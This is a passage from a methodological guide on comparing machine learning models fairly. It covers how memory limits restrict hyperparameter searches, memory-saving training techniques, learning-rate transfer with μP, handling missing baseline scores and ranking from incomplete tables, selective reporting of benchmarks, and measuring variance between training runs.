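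Adaptive searches also make it harder to predict how much of a best score is luck. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction* (2026) used an adaptive search to tune models that predict whether a type of drug molecule will work. The best configuration scored 0.764 in a single run but averaged 0.603 over five seeds, where guessing scores 0.5. Promising trials had a standard deviation of about 0.043, which the paper measured on the search's initial random trials. With that spread, even the best of 1,000 independent trials would on average be only about 0.14 above the mean, which is less than the observed drop of 0.161. The paper treats the agreement between the observed drop and its predicted drop as only qualitative, because the rest of the search was not random.

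The simplest solution is to use random search for the comparison, even if an adaptive method later finds the configuration for the final model. If the adaptive search began with a random phase, the formulas apply only to the trials from that phase. Lourie and colleagues point out that researchers can also stop poor runs early without breaking the assumption if they fix the stopping thresholds beforehand. A full grid search works too if researchers recorded every score. The unbiased formula then gives exactly the average best score of n points drawn at random from the grid.

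If the adaptive search is part of the comparison, researchers have to repeat the whole search several times with different seeds and plot the best score so far after each trial. *Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting* (2026) plots scores against the number of trials in this way, with confidence intervals for the randomness of the search methods. Repeating the search is practical for small models. If researchers can run only one search for a large network, they can still plot the best score so far in the order the trials ran, and state that another search might have progressed faster or slower.

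## When memory limits restrict the new model's search

A new architecture often needs more memory than its baselines, so its largest configurations may not fit on the researchers' graphics card. How much this matters depends on whether the configurations left out of the search are likely to include the best ones.

### What fills the memory

Training uses memory mainly for the weights, their gradients (how the loss changes with each weight), the optimizer state (such as the running averages Adam keeps for each weight) and the activations. Activations are the outputs of each layer, which training reuses to calculate the gradients.

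The first three depend on the number of weights. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts 16 bytes per weight for Adam with mixed precision, which does most calculations with 16-bit numbers. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each, and the optimizer takes 12 for a 32-bit copy of the weight and two running averages. For other setups, *MegaTrain* (2026) gives a minimum of 12 bytes, and *Arctic Long Sequence Training* (Bekman, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2025) uses about 18. A Transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² weights, according to *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), so doubling the width quadruples this part of the memory and doubling the depth doubles it.

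Activation memory grows roughly in proportion to layers × width × batch size × sequence length. For GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate about 60 GB of activations with 32 sequences of 1,000 tokens. The weights, gradients and optimizer state take another 16 × 1.5 billion bytes, or 24 GB. The total of 84 GB is too much for an 80 GB card. The two scaling rules show how much halving each setting would save:

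| Setting halved | Weights, gradients and optimizer state (GB) | Activations (GB) | Total (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 60 | 84 |
| Width | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Depth | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| Batch size | 24 | 30 | 54 |
| Sequence length | 24 | 30 | 54 |

For a large model, the widest configurations are usually the first to stop fitting in memory, followed by the deepest. This GPT-2 wouldn't fit on a 16 GB card at any batch size, because the first three items alone take 24 GB.

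In small models with long or detailed inputs, by contrast, activations use nearly all the memory. A model with a million weights needs only 16 MB for the first three items. *ShardTensor* (2026) reports the same pattern for scientific models with high-resolution inputs. In these cases, researchers usually reduce the batch size first, as Walker and colleagues did on EigenWorms. Shortening the input saves at least as much memory, since standard attention can also store a value for every pair of tokens, but it removes information the model may need.

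### A search cut to fit a 16 GB card

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Efficient Neural Architecture Search for Sentence-Pair Tasks*, MacLaughlin, Dhamala and colleagues (2020) used an automatic method to design recurrent cells, then replaced the LSTMs with these cells in two models that compare pairs of sentences. BiLSTM-Max has one LSTM layer and ESIM has two. Both models used word vectors from either GloVe or BERT.

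The new cells needed much more memory than an LSTM because the design method allows a separate weight matrix between every pair of a cell's six nodes. With BERT vectors, the wider versions didn't fit on a 16 GB card, so MacLaughlin and colleagues dropped widths of 1,152 and 1,536 from the search and kept 384, 512 and 768. For ESIM with new cells in both layers, they also dropped the batch size of 64, leaving 16 and 32.

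| Model with BERT vectors | Combinations of width and batch size for the LSTM | Combinations left for the new cells | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-Max | 5 × 3 = 15 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 60% |
| ESIM, new cells in one layer | 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 36% |
| ESIM, new cells in both layers | 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 | 24% |

The memory limit excluded far more of ESIM's search space than of BiLSTM-Max's because each ESIM layer has its own width. Readers can't see this difference if a paper reports only "we limited the width to 768".

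The best settings give some idea of whether the restriction mattered. For BiLSTM-Max, the new cells did best at widths of 384, 384 and 512 on the three datasets, and the LSTM, whose search went up to 1,536, did best at 512, 384 and 512, so wider cells would probably not have helped much. For ESIM with new cells in both layers, the best second-layer width was 768 on two of the three datasets and the best batch size was 32 on two, both the largest values allowed. On one dataset, STS-B, the best LSTM configuration used a width of 1,152, which was outside the new cells' search range.

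With BERT vectors, BiLSTM-Max scored 0.7, 2.4 and 3.2 points higher with the new cells than with the LSTM, even though the new cells had a smaller search space and only 200 trials, against 500 for the LSTM. The smaller search space is therefore unlikely to explain the higher scores. Other differences could explain them, as the new cells had more weights at the same width and their searches took about three to four times as long.

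With BERT vectors, ESIM with new cells in both layers scored about the same as the LSTM version (−0.2, +0.6 and +0.2 points on the three datasets). With GloVe vectors, where memory did not restrict the search, it scored lower on all three, by 2.0 points on average. MacLaughlin and colleagues report an average deficit of 0.9 points over both kinds of vectors. The memory limit can't explain that deficit, because all of it comes from the GloVe runs, but an unrestricted search might have found a larger gain with BERT.

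### Which way the cut biases the result

Removing configurations can't raise a model's best possible score, so if the restricted model still wins, the missing configurations normally can't explain the win. A win with fewer trials stands for the same reason. If the restricted model loses, one of the missing configurations might have won, so the loss is weak evidence about the architecture. It is stronger evidence if the model's best width and batch size were well below the memory limit and its scores stopped improving before width and batch size reached that limit.

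There are three exceptions. First, the same number of trials covers a smaller space more densely. Suppose good configurations make up 5% of the full space and all of them lie in the 24% that remains under the memory limit. A random trial then finds one about 21% of the time instead of 5%, and the chance of finding at least one in 10 trials rises from 40% to 90%. The restriction makes the model look easier to tune, which may partly explain a win after a short search. This matters for claims about a stated tuning budget, but much less for claims about the best score each model can reach.

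Second, when researchers run both models under the same memory limit, the baseline may be the one that would gain more from the settings the limit excludes. Some models do poorly at small widths, as Hyena did in Okpekpe and Orvieto's recall experiment. A new model that beats such a baseline at width 768 may lose to it at width 1,536.

Third, settings tuned at another size may handicap a baseline. If researchers reuse a narrow baseline's learning rate on a wide one, the wide baseline may train poorly, and the restricted model may win for that reason. The baseline needs a search at the size reported in the results table.

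### Ways to save memory and what they change

Before cutting the search space, researchers should try methods that make the larger configurations fit.

| Remedy | Effect on training or on the claim | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient accumulation | None in principle, unless examples in a batch affect one another | Less parallel computation |
| Recomputing activations | None | About 30% more computation |
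| Lower precision | More rounding error | Possible loss of accuracy |
| Splitting the model's memory over devices | None in principle | More cards and communication |
| Same cut for the baselines | Claim covers only the smaller configurations | New baseline searches |
| Comparison at fixed memory | Claim covers only the stated memory limit | Tuning every model up to that limit |

Gradient accumulation divides a batch into smaller micro-batches, processes them in turn, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once. A micro-batch of 8 examples with four accumulation steps gives an effective batch size of 32 but needs activation memory for only 8. *Enabling Large Batch Size Training for DNN Models Beyond the Memory Limit* (2021) shows that the accumulated gradient matches the full-batch gradient only if the code scales the loss correctly. If the code averages the loss within each micro-batch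 and the micro-batches are all the same size, it has to divide each loss by the number of micro-batches.

Accumulation changes the model itself if the model contains batch normalisation, which rescales each example using the mean and variance of the examples processed with it. With micro-batches, these statistics come from 8 examples instead of 32. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) points out that this changes the loss function that training minimises. The effect can be small. Sohoni, Aberger and colleagues (2019), in *Low-Memory Neural Network Training*, lost no accuracy on an image network with batch normalisation when they used micro-batches as small as 10. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, have a similar problem. Their training loss often includes a term to spread tokens evenly across the subnetworks, and in *Demons in the Detail* (2025),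 calculating this term per micro-batch gave worse results than calculating it over the whole batch.

Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*. They trained a small model that applies the same Transformer block many times to predict future states of Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. With the effective batch size held at 8,192, accuracy on test cases unlike the training data was 63.16% when the whole batch was in memory and 37.71% when it was split into four accumulation steps. The average size of the gradient rose from 0.38 to 65.46.

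They don't identify the cause. Forgetting to divide the loss by four would make the first gradient only four times as large, so training had probably also become unstable in some other way. Researchers shouldn't conclude from this that accumulation usually lowers scores by 25 points, but they shouldn't assume it is harmless. To check, they can choose a configuration that fits in memory with and without accumulation, compare the gradients on one batch, and then compare two short training runs. Shakhvalieva and colleagues also report the physical and effective batch sizes separately, which every paper that uses accumulation should do.

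Recomputing activations, also called checkpointing, is safer because it leaves the training procedure numerically unchanged. The program stores only some of the activations and recalculates the others when needed. Sohoni and colleagues cut activation memory by a factor of 5.8 on an image network and 5.7 on a translation model, with 30% more computation. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that checkpointing reduces GPT-2's activation memory from 60 GB to about 8 GB. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) recomputes only the parts that take much memory but little computation, which saves 65–70% of activation memory on two large language models. The extra computation puts the new model at a disadvantage in a comparison at equal time.

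Mixed precision saves memory mainly by shrinking the activations. With Adam, it needs 16 bytes per weight, the same as ordinary 32-bit training, which uses 4 for the weight, 4 for its gradient and 8 for the running averages. Storing everything in 16 bits halves the memory for weights, gradients, running averages and activations. When Sohoni and colleagues did this, the image network lost no accuracy and the translation model lost 0.15 BLEU, a score for translation quality. Both models in a comparison should use the same precision, because rounding may harm one architecture more than the other.

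Rajbhandari and colleagues split the gradients, optimizer state and weights across several cards, which leaves the optimization method unchanged. With 64 cards, each holds as little as 1/64 of these items, but communication increases by about 50%. If the cards also divide the batch, batch normalisation again uses fewer examples unless the cards share their statistics.

Bekman and colleagues combined recomputation with moving data to the computer's main memory and processing long sequences in pieces. This let them train a language model with 8 billion weights on sequences of 500,000 tokens on a single 80 GB card, up from 32,000 tokens with their best earlier setup. An out-of-memory error in a standard library is therefore weak evidence that a configuration can't run on a given card, though the configuration may run too slowly for a search with hundreds of trials.

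If the configurations still don't fit, researchers can restrict the baselines' search in the same way. When the baseline search was random and its trial scores are available, they can do this without new training by discarding the trials outside the restricted space and choosing the best of the rest. MacLaughlin and colleagues used an adaptive search, so the LSTM's remaining trials would not be equivalent to a fresh search of the smaller space. The results table should also keep the baseline's unrestricted score, because a reader whose GPU has more memory could use the unrestricted baseline.

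The other option is to compare the models at fixed memory, much as The Well's 12-hour limit fixed the training time. Each model gets the same number of gigabytes and may use them for width, depth or batch size. A smaller maximum width then counts as a disadvantage of the new architecture, and if it performs worse than the baselines, that result is useful to anyone with the same card. The software versions also need to match. Bekman and colleagues traced more than 3 GB of excess memory use to a bug in some versions of PyTorch, which could rule out one of the width options on a 16 GB card.

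### Tuning a small model and transferring the learning rate

If the wide model fits in memory but is too slow to search, researchers can tune a narrow version and use its learning rate for the wide one. The wide model still has to fit in memory for its final runs, so a group whose 16 GB card is too small for it could tune narrow versions on that card and rent a larger one for the final runs.

With standard settings, the best learning rate usually falls as a network gets wider, because the same rate changes the weights by a larger fraction of their size. Maximal update parameterization (μP) corrects for this by adjusting the initial weights and dividing the learning rate of the hidden layers by the width. A base rate of 1.0 becomes about 0.004 at width 256 and 0.001 at width 1,024.

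Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, tested μP on networks that mix Transformer and state-space layers. The theory behind μP doesn't cover state-space layers, so it was uncertain whether the method would work. The team trained five hybrid layouts, a pure Transformer and a pure Mamba model with AdamW, each at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024. With μP, a base learning rate of 1.0 was the best on the grid in all 21 cases. With standard settings, the best rate changed with width for all seven layouts.

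On a larger set of web text, they measured how much the loss rose at width 1,024 when they used the narrow model's best rate instead of the best rate found at that width. With standard settings, it rose by 1.1–8.7% across three hybrids. With μP, it did not rise. The method also worked for a hybrid with 1.24 billion weights in three runs with different seeds. No rise means only that no other rate on the grid did better. On a finer grid with short runs, 1.5 or 2.0 was better than 1.0, by at most 0.6%.

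Seo and colleagues estimate that testing seven rates at width 1,024 takes 22.3 GPU-hours, while testing them at width 256 and then training one wide model takes 5.1.

If memory limits force a smaller batch on the wide model, the search on the narrow model has to use that batch size too, because the best base learning rate can change with batch size. When Seo and colleagues reduced the batch size from 64 to 8, the best base learning rate fell from 1.5–2.0 to 0.5–1.0, and the drop was similar at both widths.

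Transfer failed or became unreliable in several other cases:

- Special scaling rules for state-space layers, which other researchers had derived for pure state-space models and a simpler optimizer, gave 5.6–7.7% higher loss than plain μP on three hybrids. The best rate also moved with width.
- With plain stochastic gradient descent, the best base rate for one hybrid was 1,000 at width 256 and 3,000 at width 1,024. The narrow model diverged at 3,000.
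- With Muon and its own recommended scaling, the best rate halved between widths 256 and 1,024. Keeping the old rate cost 3.6% on one hybrid and 7.8% on another.
- On WikiText-2, a small dataset that the short runs passed through about seven times, training loss favoured a base rate of 1.0 but validation loss favoured 0.1.

The WikiText-2 result matters most for small benchmarks. Seo and colleagues mainly judged transfer by training loss, which doesn't measure overfitting, so a group working with a few hundred time series still needs to check the learning rate and regularisation on validation data at the final width. The standard diagnostic for μP can't replace this check. It tests whether activations stay the same size as width grows, and the hybrids failed it even though their learning rates transferred.

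μP corrects for width, but a memory limit may also force the search to use a shallower model. In that case, the learning-rate rule by Chen and colleagues may help. Its predictions correlated well with the highest usable rates from a grid search (0.84 for fully connected networks and 0.86 for convolutional ones), but the search looked only at the first epoch.

A comparison of μP with standard settings also needs a fair baseline. In the longer experiments, every run with standard settings diverged at the learning rates in μP's grid (0.3, 1.0 and 3.0), which could make μP look indispensable. Seo and colleagues therefore gave the standard version its own grid, from 0.0003 to 0.03, at each width. At width 1,024, the standard version's best losses on two hybrids were 3.210 and 3.186, only about 1% worse than μP's 3.171 and 3.158. On a version of Nemotron-H, a hybrid design by Nvidia, the standard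 settings did slightly better than μP at width 1,024 and 16 layers, with a loss of 3.356 compared with 3.369. The main benefit of μP here is a search that takes less compute. A paper that uses μP for a new architecture should either use it for the baseline as well or tune the baseline's learning rate at full size.

### A sample disclosure

A good disclosure gives the memory limit, the configurations it excluded and the likely effect on the result. For MacLaughlin and colleagues' ESIM model with BERT vectors and new cells in both layers, it could read:

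> We trained every model on a 16 GB card. Our model did not fit at widths of 1,152 or 1,536, and we excluded batch size 64 to save memory. This left our model with 18 of the 75 combinations of width and batch size we allowed for the LSTM. We ran 200 trials for our model and 500 for the LSTM. On two of the three datasets, our best configuration used the largest width allowed, so a wider version might score higher. The 0.2-point deficit on SICK-R may therefore come from the memory limit and is not evidence that our architecture is worse. We did not test whether our leads on MRPC and STS-B hold at larger widths.

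## When a baseline has no result on a benchmark

A memory limit can shrink a new model's hyperparameter search, and it can also leave a baseline with no score on a benchmark. How to treat the missing score depends on what caused it.

### What an empty cell shows

| Cause | What the gap shows about the model | What the paper should report |
|---|---|---|
| Never run | Nothing | Why the authors left the task out |
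| Out of memory | This configuration doesn't fit on this machine | Card, batch size, memory-saving methods tried |
| Diverged | Training is unstable at the settings tried | Settings and number of failed runs |
| Code unavailable | Nothing about accuracy, but the model is harder to use | Whether the authors asked for the code |
| Incompatible metric | A score exists but isn't comparable | The published score and its metric |

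A memory failure shows that a run needed more memory than the machine had available. Entering it as zero would mean that the model got every test example wrong, which nobody has observed. *One Table, Many Queries* (2026), a benchmark of models for tabular data, reports such failures well, listing each one by method, dataset and seed. Six of its 270 planned runs on filling in missing values ran out of GPU memory. One method failed on a dataset with seeds 1 and 2 but not with seed 0, so a single failed run doesn't prove that a model can never fit in memory.

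Some gaps come from software bugs. *AMLB* (2022) compares AutoML programs, which choose and tune models automatically. Memory and time limits caused most of the failures, but one program, MLJAR, also had 284 failures that came almost entirely from three bugs. Those gaps are weak evidence about MLJAR's method, but they matter to anyone who wants to use the program.

A baseline may also have no result because it was not designed for the task. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) ran each model only on datasets within the model's stated limits. For TabPFNv2, a pretrained network for tabular data, the limits are 10,000 training examples, 500 features and 10 classes.

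Divergence is harder to interpret because a lower learning rate often prevents it, so the cause may be an inadequate hyperparameter search. An incompatible metric is the easiest problem to fix if the baseline's developers released their predictions, since anyone can rescore them without retraining the model. Gaps in the same table can have different causes, as they do in Oury and colleagues' time series table.

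### How the treatment can decide the winner

Suppose a new model scores 90, 60, 70 and 50 on four tasks. The baseline has no result on the first task and scores 66, 74 and 52 on the others.

| Treatment of the gap | New model | Baseline | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the available scores | 67.5 | 64.0 | New model |
| Use only the shared tasks | 60.0 | 64.0 | Baseline |
| Enter zero | 67.5 | 48.0 | New model |
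| Fill in the baseline's own average (64) | 67.5 | 64.0 | New model |
| Fill in the new model's score plus the baseline's average lead (94) | 67.5 | 71.5 | Baseline |
| Rank the missing entry last (average rank, lower is better) | 1.75 | 1.25 | Baseline |
| Allow any score from 0 to 100 | 67.5 | 48.0–73.0 | Undecided |

Averaging the available scores is misleading here because the first task, where the baseline has no result, seems easy and raises only the new model's average. The baseline scores higher on all three tasks where both models have results. Comparing only those tasks is fairer, but it leaves out the new model's best result.

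Running the baseline is the best solution when it is affordable. The new run should follow the same protocol as the rest of the row and get a proper search, or the gap will just become a weak score. If the baseline can't run, the authors should report the break-even value, the score on the missing task at which the two averages would be equal:

break-even value = sum of the new model's scores − sum of the baseline's available scores = 270 − 192 = 78

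The baseline would need more than 78 on the first task to lead across all four, so it could score almost 12 points below the new model on that task and still do so. If similar models usually score about 85 on the first task, the baseline would probably lead overall, but if they usually score about 60, it would probably trail.

If the baseline lacks results on several tasks, the same subtraction gives the total it needs on them, and dividing by the number of missing scores gives the average. On a scale from 0 to 100, a break-even value above 100 means the new model leads whatever the missing score is, and a value below 0 means the baseline leads. The break-even value is uncertain because it depends on every score in both rows. If each of the seven scores has an independent standard error of 1 point, the break-even value has a standard error of √7, or about 2.6 points.

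A note under the table could read:

> The baseline ran out of memory on task 1 with a 16 GB card and batch size 1. On the three tasks that both models completed, its average score is 64.0 and ours is 60.0. Our model scores 90 on task 1, so the baseline would need to score above 78 there to have the higher average over all four tasks.

### Dropping tasks or filling in scores

People who run large benchmarks face the same choice for dozens of models at once. *AMLB* rejects averaging over available results because failures were more common on large and imbalanced datasets, which may also be harder. A program that crashes on hard tasks could then get a higher average than one that completes them. *AMLB* instead fills each gap with the score of a constant predictor, which ignores the input and always predicts the class frequencies or the average value. It also rejects using a random forest's score,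 because training one takes a long time on large datasets and failing programs would have received a result they might not have managed to produce.

They describe this treatment as very penalising and think that unreliable software deserves it. That is reasonable for a program that has to return an answer on a specified machine, but less so in a paper about a new architecture, where the baseline may have failed only because it was run on a GPU with too little memory.

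*fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, replaces a model's missing or invalid score according to what caused the problem. If a model crashes or runs out of time, it gets the score of Seasonal Naive, which repeats the values from the previous season. If a pretrained model has already seen a task's data, it gets the score of Chronos-Bolt, a strong model that had not seen any of the benchmark's data. The results table lists each model's number of failures and its share of tasks with data overlap.

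Filling a few gaps this way makes little difference. An ensemble of statistical models failed on four tasks, and its skill score (the average reduction in error compared with Seasonal Naive) was 20.7%. Leaving those tasks out would have raised it to about 21.5%. The problem is bigger when many gaps are filled. Because of overlap, 28% of Moirai-2.0's results are Chronos-Bolt's, so the two models' overall scores (39.3% and 38.9%) may be closer than they would be with Moirai-2.0's own results.

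Papers that reuse such a benchmark also use its replacement scores. *Tafsut* (2026), which introduces a new forecasting model, states that competitors' public scores include both kinds of replacement, while its own model was measured on all 100 tasks. The Seasonal Naive replacements probably favour the new model slightly, but readers can check how many there are.

Comparing models only on tasks they all completed avoids inventing missing scores. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of search models, ranks only models that completed every task in the chosen range. This works well there because all 55 models it analyses completed all 551 tasks. In a table with many gaps, there may be no task that every model completed. The shared tasks can also be unrepresentative. The tasks that other models share with TabPFNv2 are all small datasets, where Erickson and colleagues found that pretrained models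 do especially well. Erickson and colleagues therefore show models restricted to certain datasets on subsets of the benchmark, and provide a separate leaderboard of all models with the missing scores filled in.

*LiveHouse-TS* (2026) compares forecasting models in pairs, so each comparison needs only the tasks that both models have results on. A model's score is its average win rate over its opponents. The model stays "Provisional" until it has at least three opponents with enough shared history and a chain of such comparisons links it to the main group. The leaderboard also shows how many opponents and datasets each rank depends on. Two models may still have been compared with opponents of different strength, so their win rates aren't fully comparable.

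A statistical model can estimate a system's missing score from its other results and from other systems' results on the same task. Public leaderboards have many gaps. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a table of 188 language models and 316 benchmarks had scores in only 7.6% of its cells. Popular models and benchmarks were over-represented, which violates the usual assumption that scores are missing at random.

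*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) compared several ways to combine such scores by how well each predicted model rankings on held-out benchmarks. Filling gaps with averages and then extracting one common factor gave a rank correlation of 0.65. A similar method fitted only to the observed scores reached 0.78, and one that also allowed for each benchmark's difficulty reached 0.82. These estimates are useful for an overview of many models, but they are poor evidence about a new architecture because they assume it follows the same pattern as existing models, which the paper proposing it usually disputes.

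### Ranking systems from an incomplete table

Averages have another weakness, even in a complete table. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) points out that tasks often use metrics on different scales, so the task with the largest numbers can decide the average. In the paper's example, three systems are scored on six tasks, and lower scores are better. System A has the lowest total, 16.72 against 20.23 for system C, mainly because it scores 10 on a task where C scores 15. But C is best on three of the six tasks and A on only two.

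They propose combining ranks instead of scores. The ideal result is the Kemeny consensus, the order that disagrees with the individual task rankings on the fewest pairs of systems. Finding it can take too long when there are many systems, so they approximate it with the Borda count, which adds up each system's ranks. C then wins with the lowest total, 11, ahead of B with 12 and A with 13.

Ranks, however, discard the size of differences. If the baseline in the four-task example had scored 50 on the first task, its average would have been 60.5 against 67.5, but it would still have come first by ranks because it won three of the four tasks. Ranks also depend on which other systems are in the table. The skill score in *fev-bench* avoids the problem of scale while keeping the size of differences, because it averages each model's error relative to a fixed simple method.

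*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) extended the Borda count to tables with missing scores. For each task, the method uses every complete ranking that keeps the scored systems in their observed order. If A beat B and C has no score, there are three such rankings: CAB, ACB and ABC. C is ahead of A in one of them and ahead of B in two, so the method records 1/3 and 2/3 for these pairs. A pair gets 1 or 0 if both systems have scores, and 1/2 if neither does.

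Himmi and colleagues give a long formula for these shares, but it simplifies. If k systems have scores, a missing system is equally likely to fall into any of the k + 1 positions around them. It is ahead of the system in place r with probability r/(k + 1). Adding up the pairs gives each system an expected rank. With N systems in total, these are:

- r × (N + 1)/(k + 1) for the observed system in place r
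- (N + 1)/2 for a system with no score, which is the middle rank

The method adds these expected ranks over all tasks for each system, and the system with the lowest total ranks first. Himmi and colleagues illustrate it with ten systems on four task groups from XTREME, a multilingual language benchmark, with 18 of the 40 scores missing. The table shows six of the systems, with totals calculated from the simplified formula.

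| System | Scores available | Average of available scores | Place by average | Total expected rank | Place by expected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 3 | 86.8 | 3 | 10.6 | 1 |
| M3 | 4 | 83.1 | 6 (tied) | 19.3 | 2 |
| M7 | 1 | 92.6 | 1 | 21.2 | 5 |
| M5 | 0 | – | 10 | 22.0 | 6 |
| M4 | 1 | 88.3 | 2 | 23.4 | 7 |
| M6 | 3 | 85.1 | 4 | 26.6 | 9 |

M7 ranks first by average, but it has only one score, from a task where M0 and M3 both beat it. The ranking method corrects this and puts M0 first, but it also places M5, which has no results, ahead of M6, which has three. Because the method treats a missing result as a middling one, a weak system can rank higher by skipping tasks. For example, M6 came last in classification and would rise from ninth place to seventh without that score. A table ranked this way should therefore require a minimum number of results, as *LiveHouse-TS* does.

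When scores for individual test examples are available, the method can rank systems on each example. One version pools all the examples, and another ranks the systems within each task before combining the tasks.

Himmi and colleagues also provide a confidence interval for each pair of systems. For z direct comparisons and an accepted error rate of δ, the interval extends √(ln(1/δ)/(2z)) on either side of the observed share of wins. A difference counts as reliable if the interval excludes 0.5. With four tasks and δ = 0.05, the half-width is 0.61, so even four wins out of four aren't enough. With 500 test examples, it is about 0.055, and a system that wins 56% of them is reliably ahead. A strict two-sided interval uses ln(2/δ) instead and is slightly wider.

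To test the method, Himmi and colleagues randomly deleted scores from four language benchmarks and compared the rankings before and after. With 5–40% of the scores missing, the rank correlation was more than 10 points higher for their method than for averaging the available scores, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The two methods ranked the same system first in only 10% of cases on GLUE and 52% on GEM.

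This shows that the ranking is more stable, but not that it is more accurate, because the test compared each method with its own result on the full table. The deletions were also random, whereas real gaps often depend on a task's size or difficulty, as the failures in *AMLB* did.

### Gaps that the authors chose

Authors can also leave out benchmarks because their model did badly on them. Suppose a new model is as good as the baseline and has an even chance of beating it on each of ten benchmarks. If the authors name four of the benchmarks beforehand, the model has a 6% chance of winning on all four. But it has an 83% chance of winning on at least four of the ten, and the authors could then report only four of those wins.

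Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how the choice of datasets affects the apparent ranking of 13 forecasting models. By choosing the four most favourable datasets for each model, they could present 46% of the models as the best and 77% as among the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. With six, 77% could still appear in the top three.

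Choosing which datasets to report can also make a useless idea look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a method that compares time series after deleting the first quarter of each one. The method beat the ordinary one on all 20 datasets its inventors chose to show, and those results were accurate, but it had no advantage over the whole archive.

A reader can look for several signs of selection:

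- The paper describes datasets that don't appear in the results. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) found this in several studies.
- The authors use part of a standard collection without giving a rule for choosing it. *The UCR Time Series Archive* cites a paper that used 48 of 85 datasets.
- The authors' earlier papers or the baseline papers used a benchmark that is now missing.
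- The released code contains settings for a benchmark that the paper never mentions.

None of these proves that the researchers hid a bad result, since they may have run out of time or found a fault in the data. Running the new model on one of the omitted benchmarks is a stronger test.

There is little statistical evidence on how common selective reporting is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the ability of language models separately from benchmarks that leading AI companies report and from benchmarks they don't. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were only 0.12 units higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. This comparison requires outsiders to have tested the models on the unreported benchmarks, and outsiders rarely do this for a new architecture from a small group.

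Correcting for selective reporting is harder still. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applied a standard correction from economics to results from Papers with Code, a public collection of published scores. The method estimates the correlation between the unexplained part of a score and the decision to report it. Eight of 13 fits failed, giving an implausible correlation of exactly 1 or −1. Among the others, the estimate was 0.87 for one pair of image benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation. The correction needs a variable that affects whether authors report a score but not the score itself, such as a conference's page limit or a dataset's release date. Release dates also help explain gaps in a single table. A baseline's original paper couldn't have included a dataset released later, but if the dataset was already standard, its absence is worth questioning.

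## Measuring and reporting variation between runs

Even with matched searches, a gap between two models can come from chance, because training the same configuration twice usually gives two different scores.

### Where the variation comes from

| Source | What changes | Do new seeds cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The network's starting point | Yes |
| Data order, dropout and augmentation | What the network sees at each step | Yes, if the code draws them from the seed |
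| Hardware arithmetic | Rounding errors | Yes for one machine, but not for other GPU models or software versions |
| Data split | Which examples are in the training and test sets | Only if each seed also makes a new split |
| Hyperparameter search | Which configuration wins | Only if researchers repeat the search |

Hardware can make results vary between runs. GPUs add numbers in parallel, and *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* notes that the order of the additions can change from run to run. The sums then differ slightly, and training can amplify the differences.

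Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured these sources separately. Their five tasks were classifying images, labelling the pixels of images, two language tasks with BERT, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to immune-system molecules. For each source of variation within training, they trained a model 200 times, changing only that source. They also repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times with each of several search methods, allowing up to 200 trials per search.

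Resampling the data caused the most variance between runs. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much. Data order caused about as much variance as initial weights, and so did the hyperparameter search on average, even with 200 trials. A paper that varies only the initial weights therefore misses the largest source of variance.

The size of the test set explained most of the variation due to the data. If a model gets a share p of m independent test examples right, its accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). For 65% accuracy on 277 examples, that is 2.9 percentage points.

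Running more seeds can't remove an error that all the runs share. Suppose one search picks a configuration, and k runs then use it. If σ² is the total variance of a score and the shared choices account for a share ρ of it, the variance of the average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

If the scores of runs that share one hyperparameter search have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging any number of them estimates mean performance no more precisely than averaging two runs with everything redone, including the search. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, varying only the initial weights was never better than two such full repeats. Varying everything except the search was as good as between 2 and 100 full repeats, depending on the task. Producing 100 scores this way took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when the search was repeated each time. Most groups should therefore vary the data split,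 the data order and the initial weights together, since this needs no more runs than varying the weights alone.

### The probability that one model outperforms another

Bouthillier and colleagues propose judging a comparison by P(A > B), the probability that model A scores higher than model B in one pair of runs. Researchers train both models several times, calculate the share of pairs in which A scores higher, and resample the pairs to get a confidence interval. They conclude that A is better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. For unpaired, normally distributed scores with equal spread, a probability of 0.75 means that the average scores differ by about 0.95 standard deviations. Detecting this difference with false positive and false negative rates of 5% takes 29 runs per model. Fregonara and colleagues used 30 paired runs per architecture for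 this reason.

In simulations, comparing one run of each model gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of meaningful differences. The proposed test reduced these rates to about 5% and 30%.

The test is less reliable with few runs. If A wins three pairs out of three, every resample also contains only wins, so the interval runs from 1 to 1 and A passes the test. If the two models are identical, A still wins all three pairs one time in eight. The condition on the upper end is also weak, because intervals from small samples are so wide that they usually extend above 0.75.

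### What later measurements found

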